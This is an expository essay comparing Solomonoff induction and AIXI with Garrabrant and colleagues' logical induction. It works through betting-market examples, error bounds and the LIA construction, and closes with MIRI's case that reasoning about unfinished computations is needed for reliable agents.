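# Logical induction and Solomonoff induction as ideals for reasoners with limited computation

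## Two kinds of uncertainty and Solomonoff's ideal predictor

Solomonoff induction and logical induction are mathematical theories of how an ideal reasoner should handle uncertainty. Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff published in 1964, is a rule for predicting the next item in any sequence of observations, assuming a computer with unlimited time and memory. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a computable way to assign probabilities to mathematical sentences before anyone has proved or refuted them. A reasoner with a finite computer needs something from each theory, because it has to guess both what it will observe next and what follows from its beliefs. Researchers disagree about which kind of guess is the real obstacle to a practical agent, and some think the obstacle is deciding which computations are worth doing.

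### Empirical and logical uncertainty

Most practical questions mix two kinds of uncertainty, which Garrabrant and colleagues separate with the example of a computer that has one input wire and one output wire. An observer who knows exactly which program the computer runs may still be unsure of the output because the input depends on a coin toss she did not see. This is empirical uncertainty, which only observation can settle. Alternatively, she may have all the information but not have worked out what the program does. In the paper's example, it computes whether the 87,653rd decimal digit of π is even or odd. This is logical uncertainty, or not knowing what follows from what one already knows, and she can remove it without observing anything new.

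People routinely use probabilities to handle logical uncertainty. In *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, Yuan (2016) gives the example of the 10^100th digit of π. Most readers will give each of the ten possible digits a probability of about one tenth, although the digit is not random and nobody has proved that the digits of π occur equally often. Mathematicians do the same with large numbers. Before doing any divisibility tests, they can reasonably assign a number N a probability of 1/ln N of being prime, or roughly 1 in 230 for a number near 10^100.

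Ordinary probability theory does not allow such estimates. It requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Let φ be the sentence "the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7". If φ is true, it is a theorem of arithmetic, so every sentence implies it, including "1+1=2". Anyone who is certain that 1+1=2 must therefore be certain of φ. If φ is false, its negation is a theorem, and φ must have probability 0. In either case, φ cannot have probability one tenth. Garrabrant and colleagues trace recognition of this problem back at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1950.

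Yuan reaches the same result from the axioms of coherence, which require a set of probabilities to agree with the laws of probability and logic. Under these axioms, a tautology has probability 1, equivalent sentences have equal probabilities, and the probability of A is that of "A and B" plus that of "A and not B". Once a reasoner accepts the axioms of arithmetic, every provable sentence is equivalent to a tautology and so has probability 1. Coherence leaves a choice of probability only for sentences that the axioms neither prove nor refute, and any statement of what a particular digit of π is can be proved or refuted. This argument assumes logical omniscience, which means that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of its beliefs without having to compute them.

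### The Dutch book argument and the complaint against it

The standard defence of these laws comes from Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, who treated probabilities as betting prices. A reasoner who gives a sentence probability p will buy or sell, for p dollars, a ticket that pays one dollar if the sentence is true. A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable to the reasoner, that together guarantee it a loss. Someone who gives 60% to rain tomorrow and 60% to no rain will pay $1.20 for the two tickets. Exactly one pays a dollar, so she loses 20 cents whatever the weather. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* lists the axioms the argument supports: probabilities lie between 0 and 1, the probabilities of incompatible sentences add, and every tautology has probability 1. Some versions extend the last axiom to every logical truth.

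That last axiom causes a problem. Suppose that our reasoner prices the sentence "the 87,653rd digit is a 7" at 10 cents, and that a bookie has computed the digit and found a 7. He buys the ticket from her for 10 cents and collects a dollar. The digit is a 7 in every possible world, so her loss of 90 cents counts as guaranteed. Had he found another digit, he would have sold her the ticket and kept the 10 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues credit Ellery Eells, writing in 1990, with the point that a bookie can guarantee a profit by knowing just one logical fact that the reasoner doesn't. At full strength, then, the argument implies that anyone who doesn't know every mathematical truth is irrational.

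An earlier version of this complaint appears in *Slightly more realistic personal probability* (Hacking 2012, first published in 1967), which takes up Leonard Savage's question about a person who must bet on a remote digit of π. Under the theory, she must compute the digit even if the computation costs more than the prize. Hacking proposed counting a loss as guaranteed only if it occurs in every world she has not yet ruled out, including any that are impossible for reasons she has not noticed. For example, she may consider three sentences A, B and C without noticing that C is "A or B". All eight combinations of true and false are then open to her, and no probabilities for the three expose her to a Dutch book. Once she notices the connection, four combinations remain, and the probability of C must be at least that of A, at least that of B, and at most their sum.

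On this view, the limited reasoner is not irrational, but she gets very little guidance. Before she has computed the digit of π, Hacking's rule lets her assign a probability of either 1% or 90% to its being a 7. Garrabrant and colleagues make this objection to all proposals that relax the laws until a proof arrives. Their logical inductors are an attempt to say which probabilities are good in the meantime.

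### Building the universal semimeasure

Solomonoff's theory sets logical uncertainty aside and deals with empirical uncertainty in full generality. A predictor sees a sequence of bits one at a time and must state a probability for the next bit. Hutter (2003), in *On the Existence and Convergence of Computable Universal Priors*, points out that all problems of induction, including classification, fit this format. A Bayesian needs a list of hypotheses and a probability for each before any data arrive, and usually has to invent both.

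Solomonoff took the hypotheses to be computer programs. They run on a universal machine, a computer that can imitate any other computer. It reads a program from a tape of 0s and 1s and writes its output, bit by bit, on another tape. If fair coin flips determine the bits on the program tape, they produce a particular 10-bit program with probability 2^−10, and in general a program p of length l(p) with probability 2^−l(p). Shorter programs get larger weights only because coin flips are more likely to produce them.

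The universal semimeasure M is the probability that a machine fed in this way will print a given string first. For a string x,

M(x) = the sum of 2^−l(p) over all minimal programs p whose output begins with x,

where "minimal" means that the program contains no bits beyond those that the machine needs in order to print x. Prediction then follows from Bayes' rule. After the data x, the probability that the next bit is a 1 is M(x1)/M(x). In effect, the data strike out every program whose output disagrees with them, and the survivors keep their relative weights.

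Suppose that only two programs fit the data so far, one 10 bits long and the other 15. Their weights are 1/1,024 and 1/32,768, so the odds are 32 to 1 in favour of the shorter. If the shorter program prints a 1 next and the longer prints a 0, M gives the 1 a probability of 32/33, or about 97%. If the next bit turns out to be 0, the shorter program is eliminated and the longer one has all the remaining weight. If the two programs instead correctly predict the same next thousand bits, the odds stay at 32 to 1, because data that both programs predict is not evidence for one over the other.

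The real sum runs over infinitely many programs, so longer programs can together outweigh the shortest one. Thirty-two 15-bit programs that agree on the next bit have the same combined weight as one 10-bit program. Hutter describes M as a union of Occam's razor, which favours the simplest explanation, and Epicurus' principle of multiple explanations, which keeps every explanation that fits the data.

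The choice of universal machine is arbitrary, and a program that takes 10 bits on one machine may take 40 on another. *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction* gives the usual reply that changing the machine alters a string's complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, which is the same for all strings. This is reassuring for long sequences but less so for short ones, where a shift of a few bits could easily reverse the odds in the example above.

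M is called a "semimeasure" because M(x0) and M(x1) add up to less than M(x). Some programs print x and then stop, or run forever without printing another bit, so their weight counts towards M(x) but not towards M(x0) or M(x1). *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) interprets the missing part as the probability that the sequence ends. One can rescale M into a true probability distribution, but the result is less computable.

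### Dominance and the error bound

The environment that produces the data may itself be random, like a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. Call its true probability distribution μ, and let K(μ), its complexity, be the length in bits of the shortest program that computes μ. Hutter shows that M is equal, up to a constant factor, to a weighted mixture of distributions in which each computable distribution μ has the weight 2^−K(μ). A sum of positive terms is at least as large as any one of them, so for some fixed constant c and every string x,

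M(x) ≥ c · 2^−K(μ) · μ(x).

A predictor P dominates a predictor Q if there is a positive constant c such that P(x) is at least c times Q(x) for every finite string x. Solomonoff's predictor M dominates every computable predictor.

A predictor's loss on a sequence can be measured as −log₂ of the probability it gave to that sequence. The inequality above then implies that M's loss exceeds the true distribution's loss by at most K(μ) bits plus a constant, however long the sequence grows. If K(μ) is 100 bits, M's total excess loss is at most about 100 bits. A predictor that kept making sizeable mistakes would soon exceed that bound.

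Solomonoff's theorem states the same fact in terms of errors. The error at each step is the squared difference between the probabilities that M and μ give to a 0. The total error is the sum over all steps, averaged over the sequences that μ produces. Hutter bounds this total by (ln 2)/2 times K(μ), plus a constant, and *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity* has the same factor. If K(μ) is 100 bits, the bound is about 35, ignoring the constant. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) has a factor of ln 2 instead, which gives about 69 for the same environment, because it adds the squared errors for both symbols, and these are equal when there are only two symbols.

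A total of 35 is small for an infinite sequence. An error of 0.1 contributes 0.01 to the total, so the expected number of steps with an error at least that large is at most about 3,500. For errors of 0.5 or more, the expected number is at most about 140. The theorem doesn't limit when these errors occur, so a large one could follow a long run of accurate predictions. For deterministic environments, *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* also bounds the sum of the unsquared errors. The amounts by which M's probability for the correct next symbol falls short of 1 add up to at most K(μ) ln 2.

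The only assumption about the environment is that some program computes its probabilities. The bound is proportional to the environment's complexity, so for an environment that takes a million bits to describe, it is about 347,000.

### Why no computer can run it

A computer can approximate M(x) from below by running all programs in parallel, a few steps of each at a time, and adding a program's weight to a running total whenever it prints x. The total approaches M(x), but the computer can't determine how much weight remains to be added, because programs that haven't printed x yet may still do so. Predictions are harder to compute because each is a ratio of two such totals, and the ratio can rise or fall as the totals grow. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) classifies the predictions as limit-computable, meaning that a computable sequence of guesses approaches the right value, but there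 is no way to know how close the current guess is.

No cleverer method would get round this. For any predictor that a computer can run, we can build a sequence by running the predictor at each step and choosing as the next bit the one to which it gives the lower probability. The sequence is computable because the predictor is. The predictor gives each bit a probability of at most one half, so it gives the first n bits together a probability of at most 2^−n, while the true distribution gives them probability 1. No fixed constant can make up that difference for every n, so the predictor does not dominate the true distribution. Its error is at least one half at every step, while the errors of M on the same sequence have a finite total.

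Hutter proves more generally that no semimeasure computable to any requested accuracy dominates all computable distributions, so a predictor cannot be both computable and universal in Solomonoff's sense. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) uses a computable sequence of this sort to show that the rescaled version of M is also uncomputable.

Li and Teng measure how closely a predictor approximates the universal mixture M by η, the expected extra loss in bits over the whole sequence when the data come from M itself. Any predictor with a finite η has a finite total error in every computable environment μ, but the bound gains a term proportional to η · 2^K(μ), where K(μ) is the complexity of the environment. With a complexity of 20 bits and an η of 0.01 bits, that term is above 10,000, compared with 20 for the term that the exact mixture already has. Li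 and Teng prove that this penalty does occur in infinitely many environments. They take a predictor that matches M everywhere except after one rare opening, where it guesses fifty-fifty for a very long time. Data drawn from M rarely begin with that opening, so η stays small, but in an environment that always begins that way the predictor makes all of the bad guesses. Averaged over environments by their prior weights, the extra error is only of the order of η.

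### AIXI and the charge of brute force

Solomonoff induction only predicts. Marcus Hutter added actions in 2000, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, to define an agent called AIXI. In each cycle the agent acts and then receives an observation and a reward. AIXI considers every program that would have turned its past actions into its past perceptions, again giving shorter programs more weight, and picks the action with the highest expected total future reward, as *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) describes. Its guarantees are weaker than those of M. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) constructs a universal prior under which an AIXI with a finite lifetime assigns all actions the same value, and argues that the agent explores too little to overcome the bias of its prior. AIXI is also further from being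 computable than M. The 2012 paper called its actions limit-computable, but *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* shows that by default they are not, and that limit-computability requires settling for an agent within some small margin of the best. AIXI does not belong to the class of environments it considers, so a world containing a second AIXI lies outside that class, as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes.

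Critics fairly call both constructions brute force. The definition of M runs every program for as long as it takes, with no penalty for running time. A 10-bit program that needs a trillion years to print its next bit has the same weight as one that prints it at once. *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021) describes even AIXItl, a bounded variant that admits only programs up to length l and running time t, as a brute-force search through all of them at every step. With l at 100 bits, that means about 10^30 programs for each decision. In 2000, Hutter himself discussed a bounded system that was certain to outplay any brute-force chess player with a given time limit. He called it practically useless, even ignoring its own enormous running time, because brute-force players with a reasonable time limit play chess badly.

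Unlimited computation makes M logically omniscient. M spreads its probability over which program produces the data, but never over what a given program will print. Suppose the shortest program for the binary digits of π has 500 bits. M's errors over the whole infinite expansion then add up to at most about 347, and beyond some point M predicts every digit with near certainty, as it would for a sequence that alternates between 0 and 1. The person who gives each possible value of the 10^100th decimal digit a probability of one tenth may have the same short program, but she cannot run it that far.

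## How a logical inductor assigns probabilities

The logical induction criterion is a weaker version of the betting test in the Dutch book argument. The bookie must find his bets with a limited amount of computation, and the reasoner fails only if her losses can grow without limit. Garrabrant and colleagues state this test in terms of a stock market, where the shares are logical sentences and the prices are the reasoner's probabilities. They then construct an algorithm, LIA, whose prices pass the test.

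### Proofs, prices and traders

Facts enter the market through a deductive process, a computable procedure that outputs a finite list of sentences Dₙ on each day n. Each list contains everything in the previous one. The paper's standard example uses Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for the whole numbers, and puts into Dₙ every theorem that has a proof of at most n characters. A database to which mathematicians submit machine-checked proofs would also qualify.

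A market is a computable sequence of price lists, P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on. The price of a sentence φ on day n, written Pₙ(φ), is a fraction between 0 and 1 that serves as the reasoner's probability for φ. A share in φ, like a ticket in the Dutch book argument, is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner must buy or sell shares at the listed price.

Garrabrant and colleagues picture the market as a spreadsheet with a row for every sentence and a column for every day, which the reasoner fills in one column at a time. This separates what she already believes from what she could work out. Most people know that "1+1 is even", but they would have to count for a similar sentence with several dozen ones. A reasoner who notices the general rule can fill in many such rows without counting each time. Garrabrant and colleagues credit the idea of learning through a betting market to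 Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, who used one in 2012 to design a learning algorithm that bets on events. They describe their own results as an extension of that work in which the events are all the sentences of a formal language.

A trader supplies a trading strategy for each day. The strategy for day n is a formula that takes the prices up to and including that day and gives the number of shares to buy in each of finitely many sentences, with a negative number for a sale. An order to buy three shares of φ at 40 cents and sell two shares of ψ at 30 cents costs 60 cents. The paper also gives a strategy that compares the price of φ with that of "not not φ", which is true in exactly the same cases. If φ costs 50 cents and "not not φ" costs 70, the strategy buys 0.2 shares of φ and sells 0.2 shares of "not not φ". The trader gains 4 cents whether φ is true or false, because the two holdings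 cancel out.

The formulas may contain prices, fractions, addition, multiplication, the larger of two numbers and a restricted form of division. These operations are all continuous, so a small change in prices produces only a small change in the trade, and a trader can't switch abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents. Suppose a sentence is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. Buyers profit below 50 cents, where the sentence is true, and sellers profit at 50 cents or more, where it is false, so a trader that switched abruptly at 50 cents would win at every price. A continuous trader that buys at low prices and sells at high ones must make no trade at some price in between.

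A trader is efficiently computable if some program writes out its strategy for day n in a number of steps polynomial in n. With a limit of n³ steps, for instance, the program can take 1,000 steps on day 10 and a million on day 100. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) says that polynomial time is not crucial to the definition, and the 2016 paper notes that a stricter limit would give less capable inductors that run faster.

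### What counts as exploitation

Many shares will have no settled value on a given day because no proof has arrived. The theory values them using worlds, each of which marks every sentence as true or false. On day n, the open worlds are those that make everything in Dₙ true and obey the rules for "and", "or" and "not". They need not obey arithmetic, so "the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7" and "the 87,653rd digit of π is an 8" can both be true in an open world until the deductive process rules that out. Garrabrant and colleagues call their approach similar in spirit to Hacking's proposal to count every possibility that the reasoner has not yet excluded. A computer can use truth tables to check whether a finite list of true and false marks belongs to an open world.

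A trader's net worth in a world is the value of its shares there plus the cash it has received minus the cash it has spent. The trader exploits the market if its net worth, taken over all days and all the worlds open on each day, is bounded below but not above.

Suppose the reasoner prices "1+1=2" at 50 cents every day, the sentence is proved on day 10, and a trader buys one share a day. On day 9, the sentence is still false in some worlds that have not been ruled out, and in those worlds the trader has lost $4.50. The proof rules those worlds out on day 10, so the trader's ten shares, bought for $5, are worth $10 in every remaining world. The trader gains another 50 cents each day after that, though it never risked more than $4.50. If the proof had never come, the trader's possible loss would have grown by 50 cents a day forever, so it would not have exploited the reasoner.

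A trader can also exploit a market's prices for sentences that are never proved. Suppose that arithmetic proves "φ or ψ" but neither φ nor ψ. A trader that buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents has spent $5. Once the deductive process announces "φ or ψ", at least one of them is true in every open world, so the shares are worth at least $10. If the reasoner keeps offering those prices, the trader can repeat the purchase indefinitely.

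A market satisfies the logical induction criterion, relative to a given deductive process, if no efficiently computable trader exploits the market. Such a market is called a logical inductor. Traders may still win limited amounts, so the bookie who has computed the 87,653rd digit of π can take 90 cents from a logical inductor. The criterion rules out efficient methods of winning unlimited amounts at limited risk.

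### How LIA sets its prices

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that every deductive process has a computable logical inductor. They do this by constructing an algorithm, LIA, that simulates the traders and sets each day's prices so that the traders' combined trades can earn at most a tiny amount. LIA has three parts, MarketMaker, Budgeter and TradingFirm.

MarketMaker deals with a single trading strategy. Since the strategy is a formula, MarketMaker can calculate what it would buy at any prices before setting them. Suppose that the strategy combines two simpler ones that trade the same sentence. At a price of p, the first buys 0.8 − p shares and the second buys 2(0.3 − p), with negative amounts meaning sales. The first bets as though the sentence had a probability of 80%, and the second as though it had a probability of 30% but with twice the response to any difference in price. Together they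 buy

(0.8 − p) + 2(0.3 − p) = 1.4 − 3p shares.

The strategies' combined purchase is zero when p is 7/15, or about 0.47. At that price the first strategy buys a third of a share and the second sells a third, so together they gain nothing whether the sentence is true or false. At a price of 0.40, they would together buy 0.2 shares for 8 cents. These would be worth 20 cents if the sentence were true, a profit of 12 cents.

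When a strategy buys at every price, MarketMaker sets the price at 1, where a buyer has nothing to gain, and when a strategy always sells, it sets the price at 0.

With several sentences, the number of shares that a strategy buys in one may depend on the prices of the others, so MarketMaker has to find all the prices together. The paper treats a list of k prices as a point in a k-dimensional cube and defines a map from the cube to itself. Each sentence's new price is its old price plus the number of shares that the strategy would buy, cut off at 0 and 1. The map is continuous because abrupt trades are banned, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it leaves at least one point unmoved. At that point the strategy buys only at a price of 1 and sells only at a price of 0, so it cannot profit in any world.

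Brouwer's theorem guarantees that such a point exists but gives no method for finding it. In the example above, the map sends p to 1.4 − 2p. If we start at 0.5 and apply it repeatedly, we get 0.4, 0.6, 0.2 and 1, after which the price alternates between 0 and 1 and never settles at 7/15. MarketMaker therefore searches by brute force, trying one list of fractions after another until it finds prices at which the strategy can gain at most 2^−n dollars on day n, whichever world is real.

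It needs this small tolerance because the exact answer may be irrational. For instance, a strategy that buys 0.5 − p² shares stops trading only when the price p is 1/√2. In the first example, a price of 0.47 leaves a net sale of 0.01 shares, which earns 0.47 cents if the sentence is false. That is within the tolerance of 0.78 cents on day 7, but above the tolerance of 0.39 cents on day 8. The tolerances for all days add up to $1, so the strategy can never gain more than $1 in total.

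Vladimir Vovk and colleagues had used the same idea in the 2000s, in a method they called defensive forecasting. A forecaster announces a probability for each event in turn, and an opponent bets against it. If the opponent's bets vary continuously with the announced probability, the forecaster can always choose one at which the opponent makes no money.

### From one trader to all of them

The criterion covers infinitely many traders, but MarketMaker handles only one strategy at a time. LIA therefore combines all the traders' strategies into one. One trader's unlimited losses could then cancel out another's unlimited profits, so Budgeter caps each trader's losses. Suppose a trader has a budget of $5 and is already $3 down in some open world. If today's trade could lose another $4 there, Budgeter halves the trade so the trader loses at most the remaining $2. It makes this calculation for every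 open world and applies the greatest reduction that any of them requires. If the trader's original trades had already lost the full $5 in a world that was open at the time, Budgeter stops the trader permanently.

Budgeter also lets proofs influence LIA's prices, apart from anything that the traders compute for themselves. MarketMaker does not use proofs and guards against losses in every world, including those that the deductive process has ruled out. While φ is undecided, buyers lose in some open worlds and sellers lose in others, so the budgets restrict both sides. Once φ is proved, a trader that begins to buy it cannot lose in any open world, so Budgeter does not restrict its purchases. Sellers still have limited budgets, so the price has to rise towards $1.

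TradingFirm forms the combined strategy from a list of all efficiently computable traders. No algorithm can decide in general whether a program runs in polynomial time, so TradingFirm lists pairs of a program and a polynomial f. On day n it runs the program for at most f(n) steps, and if the program has not produced a valid strategy by then, that trader does nothing that day. Every entry on the list is therefore efficient, and every efficient trader appears somewhere on it. The k-th trader joins on day k, so the combined strategy includes only finitely many traders on any day.

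Nobody can know in advance how much a successful trader will have to risk losing, so TradingFirm includes the kth trader once for every budget of b = 1, 2, 3, … dollars and multiplies each copy's trades by 2^−(k+b). There are infinitely many budgets, but on any given day all those above some computable size leave the trader's orders unchanged, so TradingFirm can add up their weights in one step. The weighted budgets total $2, which is the most the firm can lose.

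Suppose the tenth trader on the list could exploit LIA's prices with a budget of $5. TradingFirm carries out 1/2^15, or 1/32,768, of this trader's trades. The firm's winnings would then also grow without limit, because a fixed fraction of an unlimited sum is unlimited and the other traders can cost the firm at most $2. But MarketMaker chose the prices so that the firm never gains more than $1, so no such trader can exist. These $1 and $2 limits also keep the budgeted trader's winnings from LIA below $3 times 32,768, or about $98,000.

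Each day, TradingFirm computes a strategy from the earlier prices, and MarketMaker finds new prices that defeat it. These prices become LIA's probabilities for the day, and every sentence the strategy does not mention gets a probability of 0. The brute-force search makes the procedure far too slow for practical use. Garrabrant and colleagues call it a Solomonoff-style approach to logical uncertainty. Like Solomonoff induction, it uses weights that shrink by powers of two along an infinite list of programs.

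### Why the prices settle

Garrabrant and colleagues prove their results about good reasoning for every logical inductor, not only for LIA. They usually argue that if the prices lacked some desirable property, an efficiently computable trader could exploit them.

In the simplest case, convergence, the price Pₙ(φ) of each sentence φ approaches a limit P∞(φ) as n grows. Suppose instead that the price of some sentence both fell below 40 cents and rose above 60 cents infinitely often. A trader could buy one share whenever the price was below 40, wait until it was above 60, and sell. It would make more than 20 cents on each round and never be more than 40 cents down. The trader doesn't have to predict the swings. It only needs the two thresholds written into its program, and some trader on the infinite list has suitable ones.

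This sketch breaks the rule against abrupt trades, so the full proof uses a trader that buys gradually as the price falls and sells gradually as it rises. The trader also keeps count of its shares so that it never holds more than one. If it instead bought 10 shares in one round, 100 in the next and 1,000 in the one after, it would profit every time, but its possible losses would have no limit, so it would not count as exploiting the market.

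The limiting prices are also coherent in the sense Haim Gaifman formalised in 1964. Theorems therefore converge to a price of 1 and refutable sentences to 0. Suppose the limiting prices of two incompatible sentences did not add up to the price of their disjunction, with φ settling at 40 cents, ψ at 20 cents and "φ or ψ" at 70 cents. Once the deductive process had shown that φ and ψ exclude each other, a trader could buy one share of each for a total of 60 cents and sell a share of "φ or ψ" for 70. The two shares it bought would always be worth the same together as the one it sold, so it would gain 10 cents every day.

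Coherence in the limit is a modest achievement. A procedure that assigns every sentence a probability of 0 and changes it to 1 once the sentence is proved also ends up with the right value for every provable or refutable sentence. But it learns nothing from earlier proofs, and it treats every theorem as certainly false until it is proved.

### Learning theorems before their proofs arrive

The stronger results concern sequences of sentences φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, … that a program can write out in polynomial time. A logical inductor assigns probabilities p₁, p₂, p₃, … to the sequence in a timely manner if the gap between Pₙ(φₙ) and pₙ shrinks to zero as n grows. The values Pₙ(φₙ) lie on the diagonal of the spreadsheet, which holds the probability of the first sentence on day 1, the second on day 2, and so on. The definition doesn't limit how long the gap takes to become small, so "timely" is relative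 to when proofs arrive and does not promise fast learning.

Any polynomial schedule gives the same result as checking one sentence a day. The even-numbered sentences form an efficiently computable sequence, and so do the odd-numbered ones. If a theorem about timely learning applies to both, the inductor eventually keeps up with two sentences a day. The same argument applies to the sequence whose n-th member is sentence number n².

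If all the sentences in such a sequence are theorems, a logical inductor assigns them probabilities approaching 1 in a timely manner. If all of them are refutable, the probabilities approach 0. This property, called provability induction, holds however long the proofs are. For example, even if the proof of φₙ does not arrive until day 10^n, the price of φₙ is already close to $1 on day n for all sufficiently large n.

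If this failed, the price of φₙ on day n would be below, say, 90 cents infinitely often. A trader could buy one share on such a day and hold it, perhaps for a very long time, until the deductive process proved the sentence and the share was worth $1. It could then buy a share of the next sentence in the sequence priced below 90 cents. It would make at least 10 cents each time and never have more than 90 cents at stake, so its profit would grow without limit.

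The trader's program writes out the sentences and bets on them without proving any. Other traders on the list bet just as confidently on sequences that contain false sentences, and they eventually exhaust their budgets. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the process to G. H. Hardy's dealings with Srinivasa Ramanujan, who produced striking mathematical claims, often without proofs. After Hardy had verified enough of them, he had reason to trust the next one before he could check it.

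"Logical Induction" gives the example of a slow program, prg, that outputs 0, 1 or 2 for every input, although the axioms cannot prove this general statement. For any particular n, running the program proves that prg(n) is 0, 1 or 2, but this may take an enormous amount of time. The sentence "prg(n) is 0, 1 or 2" is easy to write down, so provability induction applies. The inductor comes to assign it a probability near 1 by day n, long before anyone could have run the program on n.

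### Learning how claims fit together

Even when the output is known to be 0, 1 or 2, none of the sequences "prg(n) = 0", "prg(n) = 1" and "prg(n) = 2" need consist entirely of theorems, so provability induction does not fix their probabilities. But another theorem constrains their sum. If the axioms prove, for each n, that exactly one of a fixed number of sentences is true, then the sum of those sentences' probabilities on day n approaches 1 as n grows.

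Suppose the three prices on the diagonal were repeatedly 50, 40 and 30 cents, a total of $1.20. A trader could sell one share of each sentence. Exactly one of the three is true, so the trader would eventually owe $1 and keep 20 cents, without guessing the output. If the prices added up to 80 cents, it would buy all three and again make 20 cents. This is the Dutch book from the example of rain and no rain, except that some time may pass before the market's loss is certain. Until the deductive process has shown that only one of the sentences is true, there may be an open world in which all three are true, and in that world the trader that sold them is down $1.80. The trader therefore completes one round before it starts another.

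The separate prices can still move within this constraint. If prg outputs 2 more often when some other program outputs 17, traders can profit from the connection until the prices reflect it. Garrabrant and colleagues prove a general version of this for any linear relations among truth values that a program can write out in polynomial time. If exactly three sentences in each group of seven are true, the sum of the seven prices approaches 3, even while nobody can say which three are true. If the first sentence in each pair implies the second, the second's price ends up no lower than the first's, apart from an error that shrinks to zero.

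Hacking's rule requires much the same relations, but only once the reasoner has noticed them. A logical inductor's probabilities come to satisfy such relations before the deductive process has proved the particular instance, because a trader programmed with the general pattern profits from any violation that persists.

### A tenth for a digit of π

The remaining theorem concerns sentences for which no such pattern helps. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of the sequence of sentences "the Ack(n,n)-th decimal digit of π is a 7", where Ack is the Ackermann function, which grows so quickly that Ack(4,4) is far too large to write out in decimal. The sentences are short, and each is provable or refutable, but finding out which would take an infeasible amount of computation.

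A sequence of provable or refutable sentences looks random to a limited reasoner, or is pseudorandom with frequency p, if no efficient rule can pick out an infinite subsequence in which the fraction of true sentences tends to anything other than p. The rule may use the market's prices and give sentences fractional weights. By the theorem, a logical inductor's probabilities for any such sequence approach p in a timely manner. If the sentences "this digit is a 7" about these far digits of π are pseudorandom with frequency 1/10, their prices on the diagonal approach 10 cents.

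Suppose the price was below 9 cents infinitely often. A trader could buy shares at those prices, limiting how many purchases are unsettled at any one time. Its buying rule is an efficient way to pick out sentences, so by the definition about one in ten of the sentences it picks will be true. After 1,000 of its purchases have been settled, it has spent at most $90 on them and received about $100. Early bad luck could put it behind, but only by a finite amount, because the fraction of winning shares tends to a tenth and every share costs less than 9 cents. In the long run its profit grows without bound. If the price were above 11 cents infinitely often, the trader would sell instead.

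Unlike Hacking's rule, the criterion determines a long-run value for such sentences. The value of 1/10 depends on the unproved assumption that no efficient method predicts these digits. If such a method existed, some trader would use it, and the prices would follow its predictions. Once the deductive process settles a particular digit, the price of that sentence moves towards 0 or 1, while later sentences on the diagonal stay near 10 cents.

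Some unpredictable sequences have no stable frequency. The paper describes one that comes in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 sentences and so on. All the sentences in a block are true if a particular distant digit of π is even, and false if it is odd. The tenth block contains a billion sentences, about nine times as many as all the earlier blocks together. If it is true and the next block is false, the overall fraction of true sentences is at least 90% at the end of the tenth block and at most 10% at the end of the eleventh. A reasoner who gives every sentence a probability of one half will look badly calibrated on most days, although she has no efficient way to do better. Garrabrant and colleagues extend the theorem to this case by testing only selection rules that space their choices far enough apart for earlier answers to arrive in between. Under that test the frequency is one half, and the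 probability the inductor gives the nth sentence on day n also approaches one half.

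## The case that reasoning about computations is the missing ingredient

A logical inductor eventually gives sensible odds on claims that nobody has had time to check. The researchers who have argued most firmly that practical agents need this ability worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the mathematical foundations of AI safety. The 2016 paper on logical induction was written there, but the argument is older. In the abstract of *Questions of Reasoning Under Logical Uncertainty*, which MIRI announced in *New report* (2015), Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein state that most practical reasoning involves some logical uncertainty, that no satisfactory theory of it exists, and that building highly reliable artificial reasoners will require a better one.

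Put together from their papers, talks and essays, the argument has five steps:

1. A limited agent often has the data and a hypothesis about them but can't work out what the hypothesis predicts.
2. Solomonoff induction assumes that every prediction is available for free, so a better prior over observations doesn't solve the problem.
3. An ideal that ignores the cost of computation can still guide practice, as Solomonoff's does.
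4. Logical induction is the corresponding ideal for uncertainty about computations.
5. Practical systems that approximate a known ideal should be easier to understand and to make reliable.

### Hypotheses whose predictions nobody has worked out

Andrew Critch introduced the problem with three bets in his slides on the 2016 paper he wrote with Garrabrant and others. The first is that a ten-sided die will show a 7, which has a probability of 10% however long one thinks about it. The second is the same bet after seeing a snapshot of the roll, where the probability might start at 10%, reach 15% after a day of calculation and end at 16% with unlimited time. The third is that the tenth digit of the square root of 10 is a 7. Someone might give this a probability of 10% after a minute, 1% after a day and 0 in the end. Probability theory describes what the final probabilities should be, but it has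 no rules for how they should change while someone is still thinking about observations already made.

Mathematicians often lack such rules. In 2014, Yitang Zhang published a proof that infinitely many pairs of primes lie within a fixed distance of each other. The twin prime conjecture is the claim that infinitely many pairs differ by exactly 2. Garrabrant and colleagues were tempted to become more confident in the conjecture after Zhang's proof, but they had no theory of how much more confident to become.

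The same gap affects beliefs about the physical world. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of the difficulties facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, describes an agent who might know the true laws of physics and the initial state of her universe but could infer their consequences only very roughly. She would have no empirical uncertainty about which universe she was in, but would still be unsure of most of what happens there.

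This is a problem for learning as well as for prediction. Bayes' rule updates the odds of a hypothesis according to the probability it assigned to what was observed. Suppose a reasoner gives probability 1/2 to each of two hypotheses about a sequence of bits: that they are fair coin flips, and that they are the output of a particular program whose next bit would take her a year to compute. The next bit is a 1. The probability of the program hypothesis should rise to 2/3 if the program outputs a 1 at that step, and fall to 0 if it outputs a 0. She has both the observation and the program's code, but she can't tell which update to make until she has spent a year on the computation.

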